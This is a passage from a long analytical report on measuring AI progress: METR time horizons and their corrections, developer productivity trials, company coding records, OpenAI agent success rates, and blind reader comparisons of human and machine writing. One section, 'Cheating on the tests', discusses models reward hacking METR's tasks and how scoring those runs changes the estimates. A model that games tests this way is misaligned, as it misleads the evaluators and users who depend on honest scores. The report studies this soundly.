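A horizon that doubles every 196 days grows about 3.6-fold in a year, while one that doubles every 89 days grows about 17-fold. Progress sped up on both suites, so the new tasks don't fully explain the speed-up. But they did make it look larger, because METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR had no rigid rule for choosing the new tasks and thinks they probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

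Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, and they point out that an important strength of the trend is that METR estimates the horizons without using release dates. METR fits each model's curve without assuming anything about progress over time, so the exponential growth is an empirical finding.

### The correction of March 2026

On 3 March 2026 METR fixed a mistake that had inflated the 50% horizons of recent models. Its software had fitted h and β to the results with a penalty for large values of β, which made the models' curves too flat. METR had not intended this penalty to have any real effect.

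A strong model passes most of the available tasks, so METR has to extend the curve beyond them to find where it would drop to 50%. A flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, which raises the model's horizon. If a model passes 70% of four-hour tasks, the curve reaches 50% at about 10.6 hours with a β of 0.6 and at about 13 hours with a β of 0.5, although the model has solved the same number of tasks in both cases.

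The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Opus 4.6's fell from 14 hours 30 minutes to 11 hours 59 minutes. Earlier models' 50% horizons changed less, although some of their 80% horizons changed more.

### How far Opus 4.6's figure depends on the analysis

After finding one mistake, METR looked for other choices that might matter, using Opus 4.6 as its main example. The table shows how several changes affect the model's 50% horizon. The value for a common steepness is calculated from METR's published percentages.

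| Analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
| --- | --- |
| Corrected standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| Every task under 15 minutes treated as a success | about 9 h |
| The same steepness for every model | about 8 h 20 min |
| Adjustment for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, with the same adjustment | 5 h 20 min |

In the second row, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes. This made its results better than they really were, yet its 50% horizon fell by three hours. The standard curve predicts near-certain success on very easy tasks, so a few failures on them make the whole curve flatter. Without those failures, the curve can drop more steeply and reach 50% at a shorter task length. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. Because a model's 50% horizon can fall when its results improve, the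 measure isn't very trustworthy at this level of detail.

Errors in the task lengths also tend to raise the highest horizons. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of the "true" length, and that 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of 4. The tasks recorded as longest are therefore disproportionately those whose length METR has overestimated. METR added further random errors to the lengths, measured how much the horizons rose, and extrapolated backwards to estimate the horizons without errors, a result it considers very uncertain. In a simpler check, it counted every task longer than eight hours as eight hours long, which lowered recent 50% horizons by only 10–15%.

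Opus 4.6's figure falls 40% when only private tasks are counted, which raises the concern that the model had trained on the public ones. About 15% of the suite's 228 tasks are public, including all five RE-Bench tasks, and most of the fall comes from the model's very high scores on those five. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorized the RE-Bench ones. METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is just good at optimization problems. If so, the fall shows how much five tasks can affect the overall figure.

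All of these results are within the published interval of 5 to 66 hours, but every change in the table lowers the 12-hour estimate. METR found that errors in task lengths made little difference to 50% horizons before Opus 4.5, so at least some of the jump from late 2025 to early 2026 may be a statistical artifact. The longer rise from GPT-4's 3.5 minutes is far too large to explain this way, since even at 5 hours 20 minutes, the horizon of Opus 4.6 would be about 90 times GPT-4's.

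### Running out of long tasks

To find where a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails. None of the tasks in the January suite takes longer than 30 hours, and Claude Mythos Preview solves a large share of even the longest ones. METR added Mythos Preview to the chart in May 2026, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR had anticipated this problem. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that the tasks behind the original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR staff member doubted that colleagues could build enough similar software tasks to keep up through the end of the year. The essay also mentions agents that had written a browser or a C compiler, jobs that would take a person weeks or months, though the results weren't perfect. These projects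 were exceptionally well specified, so they don't establish a horizon of weeks, but they were further evidence that the measurements were limited by the test rather than by the models' abilities.

Marcus replies that the chart isn't really "broken", because there is plenty of room left if METR requires 80% or 95% success. He is right that an 80% horizon falls well within the range of the existing tasks, since it is a little over an hour for Opus 4.6. But that figure is imprecise, because METR found that reasonable ways of fitting the curve give 80% horizons that differ by about a factor of two.

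### Cheating on the tests

Reward hacking can also make a run's score wrong, so METR looks for it with language models, keyword searches and manual checks. Several people then review the suspicious runs and decide whether to change their scores. In January 2026, METR repaired or removed some tasks that were too easy to exploit.

Reviewers can spot a cheat and still be unsure how to score it. Take a model that attempts ten tasks of 16 hours each, solves four honestly, cheats on three and fails three. With a β of 0.6, and for simplicity using only these tasks, there are three possible horizons:

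| Treatment of the three cheating runs | Success rate | 50% horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as failures | 40% | 10 hours |
| Leave them out | 57% | 22 hours |
| Count them as successes | 70% | 43 hours |

The effect can be much larger for a model near the top of the task suite's range, where few longer tasks remain to limit the estimate. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 reportedly ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating.

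Counting a cheat as a success credits the model with work it didn't do, while counting it as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have done the work honestly. That assumption may be false, since an agent may take a shortcut simply because it is easier. Someone deciding whether to use the agent would probably still prefer the score that counts cheats as failures, because a program that only appears to work is no use to them, even if the model could have written a working one. That score may be too low for someone estimating what the model could do under better supervision.

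### Whether human time measures difficulty

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for a model by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, who are statisticians at Berkeley, tested this with METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They used the same family of methods as the Epoch Capabilities Index, but with a difficulty for each task instead of each benchmark. In their fullest version, they estimate this difficulty, d, mainly from which models solve the task, and then ask how it relates to human time:

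d = f(log2 t) + a deviation for the task and its family

METR's method requires f, the function relating the time a task takes humans to its difficulty for models, to be a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian allow it to curve, as long as it never decreases. They found that it is close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 25-minute task is on average hardly more difficult for a model than a 3-minute one.

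This makes some advances on the chart much easier than others of the same size. Increases from 3 minutes to 30 and from 30 minutes to 5 hours both multiply the horizon by 10. But a model needs only a little extra ability to make the first increase, which covers the flat stretch, and considerably more to make the second.

To check that their curve wasn't just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 families of related tasks into five groups and predicted the results for each group from the other four. Two versions of their method did better than an improved form of METR's on all 12 measures of accuracy. Much of the improvement came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, so the finding mainly affects how to read the chart in the years soon after GPT-4 and matters less for recent models.

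The same paper partly supports METR's chart. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted their estimates of each model's ability and rescaled them to fit METR's axis, the points were almost identical to METR's own. Their improved time horizons were further from METR's points. METR's straight line smooths over the flat stretch, so its chart seems to be a good record of general ability at these programming tasks, but a less accurate one of the length of task each model can do, which is what people usually quote it for.

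Human time may not predict difficulty for longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the line might become flat or steep again beyond 30 hours. They also cite evidence that human time is a poor predictor in some other fields. A METR study found that it was a poor guide to models' success at understanding videos, and Mertens and colleagues found a weak relationship across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

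### How the tasks differ from a job

The instructions for METR's tasks include everything needed to solve them. The people METR times have never seen the task, so they resemble a new employee or a freelancer more than someone who knows the project. METR acknowledges that its times probably overestimate how long an experienced insider would need. For example, a developer might take 20 minutes to fix a bug in her own code that would take a stranger three hours. A model that can only just manage three-hour tasks might fix it for her, but that would save her at most 20 minutes.

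Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, thinks the tasks are so artificial that the results provide almost no evidence about the automation of real work. He quotes METR's own list of differences between the tasks and real work: a program has to be able to score the result, no other people or agents are involved, resources are rarely scarce, and mistakes seldom have serious consequences. He also thinks the group of people METR timed is too small and unrepresentative to support the chart.

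The evidence supports part of this criticism. METR found in its original paper that agents did worse on messier tasks, and in later work that their performance dropped substantially when it judged the whole result instead of using automatic scoring. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data inside OpenAI and Google that success on real research tasks lags far behind what the chart suggests. But "almost nothing" goes too far, because METR used much the same tasks and human times for every model, so neither unrealistic tasks nor an odd sample of people can easily explain why GPT-5 does so much better than GPT-4. These problems are better reasons to doubt that a five-hour horizon means five hours of someone's ordinary work.

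### The November 2026 update and the judgement tasks

METR published a larger revision on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents results from public models on work relevant to speeding up AI research. The new suite has tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and some that are more open-ended.

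Hamza Faisal (2026), relaying a report by The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, writes that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. He gives a doubling time for the horizon of roughly 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth per year. This doubling time is longer than the 89 days in the January table but much shorter than the original 7 months.

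The two figures roughly agree with METR's earlier data. If a working week is 40 hours, Astra's horizon is about 11 times the 3 hours 34 minutes of GPT-5, which OpenAI released 13 months earlier. That is 3.5 doublings, or one every 3.7 months. The comparison is loose because the two horizons were measured on different task suites. The new tasks are also so long that estimates of their length are hard to check, and errors in such estimates were already a problem for eight-hour tasks, so "a week" may be no more exact than "several days".

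METR also included tasks that depend on judgement, and the models did much worse on them. In one, the models designed new evaluations of AI systems. METR's staff scored the designs and considered none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

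Designing evaluations and grading philosophical arguments are both hard to score automatically. A proposed evaluation can have clear instructions, working code and a sensible scoring scheme, and still measure something that nobody needs to know. A grader of philosophical arguments has to notice when a step doesn't follow, even if the paragraph around it is well written. Reinforcement learning is therefore as hard to apply to these tasks as it is to essay writing.

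The evaluation task depends on the opinions of a small group of specialists with high standards for their own field. Two kinds of task are also a narrow basis for conclusions about judgement in general. But METR's researchers have particular expertise in what makes an evaluation useful, and the designs they were choosing between differed more than slightly in quality. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long been sceptical of AI benchmarks, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results, but said that understanding them more fully would take much more work.

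To find out how fast models' judgement is improving, METR would have to give the same tasks to successive models and have people score the results each time. Poor results in late 2026 don't establish that it is improving slowly. GPT-4's time horizon on METR's programming tasks was 3.5 minutes, and a single measurement in 2023 would not have shown how quickly later models would improve.

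## Programming at work: field experiments and company records

METR's time horizons describe the fully specified tasks that a model can finish alone. Most programmers work on large, old projects with colleagues who have their own preferences about the code, and they can give part of a job to a model and do the rest themselves. Researchers have studied this kind of work mainly by timing developers and counting what they produce. The results are much less impressive than the benchmark results, although some of the best known come from models that are now old.

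### A trial with experienced developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of whether AI tools made 16 developers faster. METR ran the trial between February and June 2025 and paid the developers $150 an hour. They worked on open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The projects averaged over a million lines of code, and the developers knew them very well, having contributed for five years on average.

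Each developer listed real bug reports and feature requests, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. Developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 with it forbidden. When AI was allowed, they could use any AI tool or none, and most chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

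The outcome was the time each task took, including any changes that reviewers asked for:

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

If S is −0.25, tasks take three-quarters as long with AI. Becker and colleagues estimated S at +0.19, so tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The raw averages differed by 34%, but by chance the AI group's tasks were slightly harder, judging by the developers' own predictions. The researchers corrected for this.

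The developers defined their tasks before the tasks were randomly assigned, so writing more code with AI could not by itself make them look more productive. They wrote 47% more lines per predicted hour of work on the tasks with AI, which a study that counted lines would have reported as a large gain in productivity.

### Felt speed and measured speed

Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. After the study, they estimated a cut of 20%. On a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, they spent about 119 minutes and believed they had spent about 80. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a cut of 39% and machine-learning researchers a cut of 38%.

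The developers could tell long tasks from short ones. Their predictions had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI. But they misjudged how AI affected the time a task took.

Nobody has established why, and Nate Rush, one of the researchers, told Davison in *Does AI really make coding faster?* that the trial doesn't fully answer the question. Some developers reported that working with AI took less effort, which might make the time seem shorter. Screen recordings show that when the developers used AI, they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more writing prompts, waiting, and reading the output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code.

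Whatever the cause, the gap is a good reason to distrust surveys in which programmers estimate their own speedup, including the 12-fold estimates from Anthropic's staff.

The slowdown is a much narrower finding. Sixteen people is a small sample, and the setting was unfavourable to AI because the developers needed little help and the models lacked the unwritten knowledge that builds up in a ten-year-old project. The slowdown was larger on tasks the developers knew more about. Someone starting a small project, or working in unfamiliar code, might have saved time with the same tools. The models were also far behind those of late 2026, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon was only about an hour.

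### Why METR could not simply repeat the trial

METR started a larger version in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones submitted more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut the original developers' time by 18% (with an interval from 38% shorter to 9% longer) and the new developers' time by 4% (from 15% shorter to 9% longer), though both intervals include no effect.

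METR thinks the true gain was probably bigger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. One participant avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty hours without it.

This can hide a real effect completely. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time for three of them and makes no difference to the other seven. The true saving is 15%. If she keeps those three out of the trial, it will measure no saving.

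METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made people pickier. Some developers now ran several agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, so it was no longer clear how much time a given task had taken.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis of the same data, found a speedup of 6% overall but 12% on tasks where the developers had predicted a substantial gain. That fits METR's explanation, since developers were most likely to withhold those tasks. But the reanalysis could only use tasks that developers had submitted, so it doesn't measure how much the missing ones would have changed the average.

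METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes recent models as causing "material acceleration", which is a stronger claim than the data support. The longer account describes the data as very weak evidence about the size of the change. AI was likely speeding up developers like these by early 2026, but nobody has a trustworthy figure for how much. METR is considering running shorter experiments with better pay and assigning developers fixed tasks. Fixed tasks would solve the problem of withheld work but lose the realism that made the first trial interesting.

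### Patches that pass the tests and fail the review

A developer can save time and still produce worse code. METR (2026) therefore asked four active maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 AI-written patches for tasks from SWE-bench Verified. All but 31 of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. Five models wrote the patches, the oldest Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers didn't know who or what had written each patch.

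METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years earlier. This time, the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. To adjust for this rejection of good human work, METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI patches that had passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged the patches than when the automatic grader did.

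Maintainers objected to patches for three main kinds of reason. Some patches were wordy or ignored the project's conventions, some broke other code in the project, and some didn't properly fix the reported problem, even though they had passed tests meant to check that. GPT-5 did considerably worse on code quality than Anthropic's models. Most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality.

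METR doesn't claim that the models couldn't write acceptable patches. Each model got one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor can read a reviewer's complaint and try again. Complaints about style are often easy to fix. The review was also artificial because the maintainers couldn't run the project's usual automatic checks and may have recognized some of the old human patches. But METR told them to overlook missing tests, which helped the models.

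METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the benchmark's tests. When maintainers reviewed the 31 patches that had failed, they found a valid patch for only one of the 27 issues involved. OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark found many more faulty tests, although it looked at tasks that models often failed. If METR's assumption is wrong, the overall scores based on maintainers' reviews are somewhat too low, but this wouldn't affect the maintainers' verdict on the patches that passed the tests.

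It isn't clear whether the gap between benchmark scores and maintainers' acceptance rates is growing. Acceptance rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than benchmark scores, but the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR includes only models that were the best at their release. The study includes no models from 2026.

### More code, and more to review

Company records cover far more work than a trial can, but nobody assigns AI tools at random. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed set of changes, and developers merge it into the project once it is approved.

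Early adopters were already much more productive than their colleagues, so comparing AI users with non-users would have been misleading. The study compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and adjusted for the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Suppose a developer goes from 10 pull requests a month to 14, while those colleagues go from 10 to 11. Her output grew by a factor of 1.4 and theirs by 1.1, so the estimated effect of AI is 1.4/1.1, an increase of about 27%.

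Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and kept rising with continued use. The company met its goal in the tenth month. After strictly controlling for changes that affected everyone in a given month, He and colleagues attribute an increase of about 50% to AI at the observed level of use. Longer working time explains at most a fifth of the gain, and pull requests got larger, so developers weren't just splitting the same work into smaller pieces. The gain was concentrated in newer projects and barely visible in old ones, which is consistent with the slowdown that Becker and colleagues found in mature code.

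The extra code went to reviewers, who each handled about twice as many pull requests. Within months of the announcement, automatic review covered more pull requests than human review did, and a growing share of the remaining human reviews were approvals without a comment. Developers didn't undo or repair merged changes any more often than before. This is some evidence against a rise in obvious bugs, but little evidence about whether code that works today will be hard to change in two years.

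The company didn't limit spending on AI tools, so He and colleagues regard their result as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average. Developers also chose when and how heavily to use AI. Someone with a month of easy, well-defined work might both use AI more and finish more pull requests, and the study can't fully separate the effect of AI from the effect of easier work. Because management had made pull requests the target, employees also had a reason to produce more of them whether or not they were useful.

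Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, traced the gains further, from code to finished software. They combined GitHub records for more than 100,000 developers with data on their use of AI tools. Coding activity, measured in commits (saved changes to a project), rose 40% with tools that complete lines, 140% once developers added interactive agents, and 180% with autonomous agents. The effect on later stages was much smaller:

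| Measure | Increase with AI |
| --- | --- |
| Lines of code | 741% |
| Commits | 180% |
| Pull requests | 65% |
| Projects | 50% |
| Releases | 20% or 30% |

In its summary of the paper, MIT Sloan gives the rise in releases as 30%, while LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, gives it as 20%. Either figure is a small fraction of the rise in commits.

The paper's explanation is that people still have to do some of the steps before a release, and these hold up the rest. Demirer and colleagues put the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A standard formula with this elasticity, and with equal weights chosen here for simplicity, is

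output = (½ · A^−3 + ½ · H^−3)^(−1/3)

where A is the work AI does and H is the work people do, both starting at 1. If A rises to 2.8 and H doesn't change, output rises by only 24%. Even with unlimited A, it could rise by no more than 26%. To get further, people would have to do more themselves, or hand over some of the steps that make up H.

In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use. The near tripling of coding activity therefore did not nearly triple the software that people use. The new apps may still be good, since people have limited time to spend on apps, and much useful software never appears in a marketplace.

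### How much code models write

Technology companies often report the share of their code that AI writes. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure from Alphabet, Google's parent company, of 50% of new code at Google. This share is a poor measure of productivity. A team that used to write 1,000 lines a week could reach 50% by having a model write half of those lines, or by having it write another 1,000. The share also depends on how a company counts lines that a model suggested and a person then changed.

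Outside measurements are less open to this problem, because researchers apply one definition to everyone. A team including Utrecht University researcher Simone Daniotti analysed over 30 million Python contributions on GitHub, according to the university's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*. They estimated that developers in the United States were writing about a third of their new functions with AI by the end of 2024. The software they used to detect AI-written code makes mistakes, and the study covered only Python, before coding agents became common.

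They also found that less experienced programmers used AI most, while experienced ones gained from it. He and colleagues found no clear difference by seniority, and the very experienced developers in METR's first trial worked more slowly with AI. Familiarity with a particular project may matter more than years in the profession.

Anthropic reports that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In a note for METR, Kwa (2026) estimates what this implies for a researcher's total output. The gain is less than eightfold because coding is only part of the job. But if a line of code is as good and as concise as it used to be, coding agents more than double that output in every economic model Kwa tried. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion. The assumption about conciseness is the obvious weak point, because developers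 in METR's own trial wrote 47% more lines of code with AI and took longer to finish.

### Success rates inside OpenAI

OpenAI measures how often agents complete the tasks its researchers give them, which is closer to measuring usefulness. In its September 2026 report, OpenAI said it used an AI agent to classify each task as a success or a failure, sorted the tasks by the estimated time a person would need, and left out those with an uncertain outcome. In November, OpenAI reported that the success rate without human help had risen between March and October from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on those of four to eight hours.

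The rates vary enormously with the kind of work:

| Task | Success without help |
| --- | --- |
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for systems that run finished models | 25% |

The figures for technical questions and environments come from iXBT. Agents fail much more often at writing code for running finished models than at monitoring a training run, possibly because the code has to fit a large existing system where speed matters and mistakes have serious consequences, while monitoring requires noticing when something goes wrong.

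OpenAI's researchers still value the agents highly. In October, the median researcher's daily use of them was worth $2,400 at list prices. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026) describes a small poll in which 27 of 28 researchers preferred the latest internal model to the help of a mid-career engineer using a 2024 model. Given the results of METR's first trial, such answers are weak evidence of time saved, though preferring a tool to a colleague's help is stronger evidence than reporting that the tool feels fast.

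An agent that fails more than half the time can still be worth using. Suppose an agent has a 46% chance of completing a task that would take a researcher three hours, and she needs 20 minutes to write the request and check the result. If she does the whole task herself whenever the agent fails, she spends an average of 20 + 0.54 × 180, or about 117 minutes, instead of 180. If writing the request and checking the result take 90 minutes, the average rises to about 187 minutes, which is longer than doing the task without the agent.

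TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports OpenAI's warning that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. Agents with the same success rate could therefore speed up one team and slow down another, depending on how quickly each team can spot bad results.

### Are the real horizons minutes?

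In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses these internal figures, and similar data that Google published with Gemini 4 Argon, to compare METR's chart with real work. He calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's chart are roughly six hours for Google and nine for OpenAI, or 41 and 33 times as long. His OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for unclear or impossible requests and for faulty tools.

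OpenAI's published success rates support a figure of this size. If the typical task takes about 2.8 hours in the shorter group and 5.7 hours in the longer one, fitting METR's curve to their success rates of 46% and 35% gives an unadjusted 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. But this estimate is unreliable because it extrapolates from only two points, both far below 80%. If one request in ten was impossible for anyone, the same calculation for the remaining requests gives 26 minutes.

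The fitted 50% horizon, about 2 hours 15 minutes, is much less sensitive. It is about an eighteenth of the working-week horizon reported for GPT-6 Astra on METR's newer tasks, so Naam's gap remains even at this lower standard.

The best reply is that the two sets of times are for different people. METR times skilled programmers who are new to the project, and Naam accepts that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates reflect how long its own researchers would take, a tenfold difference in speed would shrink the gap to a factor of about three to four at 80% and less than two at 50%. But ten is the upper end, and OpenAI estimated its times instead of measuring them, so nobody knows how much of the gap this explains.

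Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on METR's chart implied. This part of his case is weaker, because the measured horizon depends on which tasks researchers choose to delegate. For example, an agent might improve from 60% to 75% on easy tasks and from 10% to 30% on hard ones. If easy tasks meanwhile fell from 80% of requests to 40%, its overall success rate would drop from 50% to 48%, even though it had improved on both kinds of task. In September OpenAI reported a similar shift towards longer and higher-level work. In November it warned that changes in what researchers delegate might also explain part of the measured improvement, which would happen if researchers had learned to send agents the tasks that agents do well.

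Naam's argument is stronger on how far to trust an agent today. Unlike METR's tasks, a researcher's request may be unclear or depend on faulty tools. Removing unclear requests from the data makes the test of the model fairer, but someone who wants to hand over an afternoon's work without checking it afterward has to count those requests.

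## Blind comparisons of human and machine writing

Researchers can't run tests on a short story as they can on a program, so they have to ask readers how well language models write prose. The usual method is a blind comparison, in which readers judge texts without knowing whether a person or a machine wrote them. Most readers do little better than chance at telling the two apart, and in several recent studies they somewhat preferred the machine's writing. But nearly all of these studies used short texts, and some used only a handful of them.

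### Two questions that readers mix up

In a blind comparison, readers may be asked which text a person wrote, which text is better, or both. They may not prefer the text they think a person wrote. For example, a reader may recognize a chatbot's style and still prefer its clear summary to a colleague's muddled one.

Readers often guess whether a person wrote a text from how good they think it is. Porter and Machery (2024) found that people with no special knowledge of poetry were right only 46.6% of the time when trying to tell poems by famous poets from ChatGPT's imitations. *How Creative is AI writing?* (Asano and Bastos, 2026) reports that readers rated the machine's poems higher for rhythm and beauty, which helped convince them that a person had written them.

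If every reader assumes that the better of two texts is the human one, and 60% prefer the machine's text, only 40% will identify the human author correctly. Readers who saw no difference would probably score about 50%, so a score well below that suggests that readers do see a difference but draw the wrong conclusion from it.

### How often readers spot the machine

Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, showed people news articles of about 200 words, some real and some written by GPT-3. Readers were right 52% of the time, compared with 86% when the machine-written articles came from a deliberately bad model. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, collected 2,318 judgments of news articles from 1,054 people, who could not reliably distinguish human articles from those of any of the six models. Accuracy was higher, about 60%, in nearly 1,500 responses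 to a quiz by the magazine CJR on the opening lines of five news stories. People who read a magazine about journalism and choose to take such a quiz are probably better at it than most.

The results for fiction are similar. Sears and Weisberg (2026), in *Bot or not*, gave 905 people two stories on the same theme, one by a person and one by ChatGPT, and asked which was which. Accuracy was about 40% in one experiment and 52% in another, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*. If about half of the 905 people took part in each experiment, 40% is too far below 50% to be chance, so many of these readers probably noticed a difference but took it as a sign of the wrong author.

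Familiarity with AI helped the readers in *Bot or not*, but literary knowledge did not. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) found a much larger effect of familiarity in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors*. They hired people to label 300 non-fiction articles as human-written or machine-written. People who rarely used language models did about as well as guessing, but the majority vote of five frequent users was wrong on only one article, even though the researchers had paraphrased or disguised some of the machine-written text.

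A majority vote is more accurate than its individual members. If each of five judges is right 90% of the time and they make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 99% of the time, with roughly three errors in 300 articles. So each of these readers need not have been nearly perfect, but the result does show that the machine's articles contained plenty of clues that most readers hadn't learned to use.

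Professional experience with language is not enough by itself to distinguish human from machine writing. In *Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?*, Farrell (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which he asked 69 professional translators to tell a human story from machine-written ones. Almost as many reversed the labels as got them right. In his newer study of library visitors, one participant, who taught French at a university and regularly checked students' work for AI use, mentioned AI and correctly identified both machine-written stories.

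How accurately readers identify machine writing also depends on how the samples are chosen. Köbis and Mossink (2021) found that readers could not tell machine poems from human ones when a person had picked the best machine poems, but could when the machine poems were picked at random. A test with hand-picked samples therefore measures the person's selection as well as the model's writing.

Even attentive readers cannot always tell whether AI wrote a story. In 2026, readers online accused three of the five winners of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI, according to Digital Trends' *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher*. A software detector supported the accusations, but a separate check by the prize's publisher was inconclusive.

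### Imitations of award-winning authors

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) provide the most detailed evidence on literary preference in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*. They recruited 28 writers from leading American creative writing programs and asked them to imitate 50 award-winning authors, including Han Kang, Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie, in excerpts of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions as the writers, with 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what should happen in the excerpt.

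The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. The 28 writers, who never judged their own excerpts, and 516 college-educated general readers compared human and machine excerpts. They chose which was better written and, separately, which was closer to the author's style. The table shows how often they chose the machine's excerpt. The figures for prompted models are calculated from the published odds ratios.

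| Readers and question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained writers, style | 29% | 74% |
| Trained writers, quality | 27% | 58% |
| General readers, style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers, quality | 57% | 70% |

The trained writers clearly preferred each other's work to that of the prompted models, but they preferred the models' work after the models were fine-tuned. General readers already slightly preferred the prompted models' writing, and fine-tuning increased that preference.

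The odds ratios make these differences look larger. Trained writers judging style after fine-tuning chose the machine's excerpt less than three times as often as the human's, but the odds ratio is 8.16. It divides the machine's odds of winning (74 to 26) by the human's (26 to 74), which gives (74/26)², or about 8. For the same reason, the "six- to eight-fold" preference for human writing over the prompted models that Chakrabarty and colleagues describe is closer to 2.5 or 3 to 1. The trained writers' preference for the fine-tuned model on quality is smaller still, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 52% to 63%.

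Fine-tuning also made the text much harder to detect. The detection program Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts and only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The trained writers were less likely to choose a prompted excerpt if it had a higher detector score. They may have disliked the clichés that also make machine text recognizable, or they may have recognized the text as machine-written and marked it down for that reason, in which case the comparison wasn't really blind. Cliché density accounts for about 16% of the relationship, so both explanations remain possible.

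The fine-tuned models had more material to practice on than the human writers did. The researchers cut each author's books into passages of 250 to 650 words and trained the model to write each passage from a summary of its contents, which is almost exactly the task in the test. Ten books of 60,000 words would provide more than a thousand such examples, while the human writers had 20 samples. The writers might have done better after months with an author's complete works, but nobody would pay them for that. Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81 per author, while the trained writers would charge $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. The $81 doesn't include the human work of turning raw passages into a book.

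### What an average preference hides

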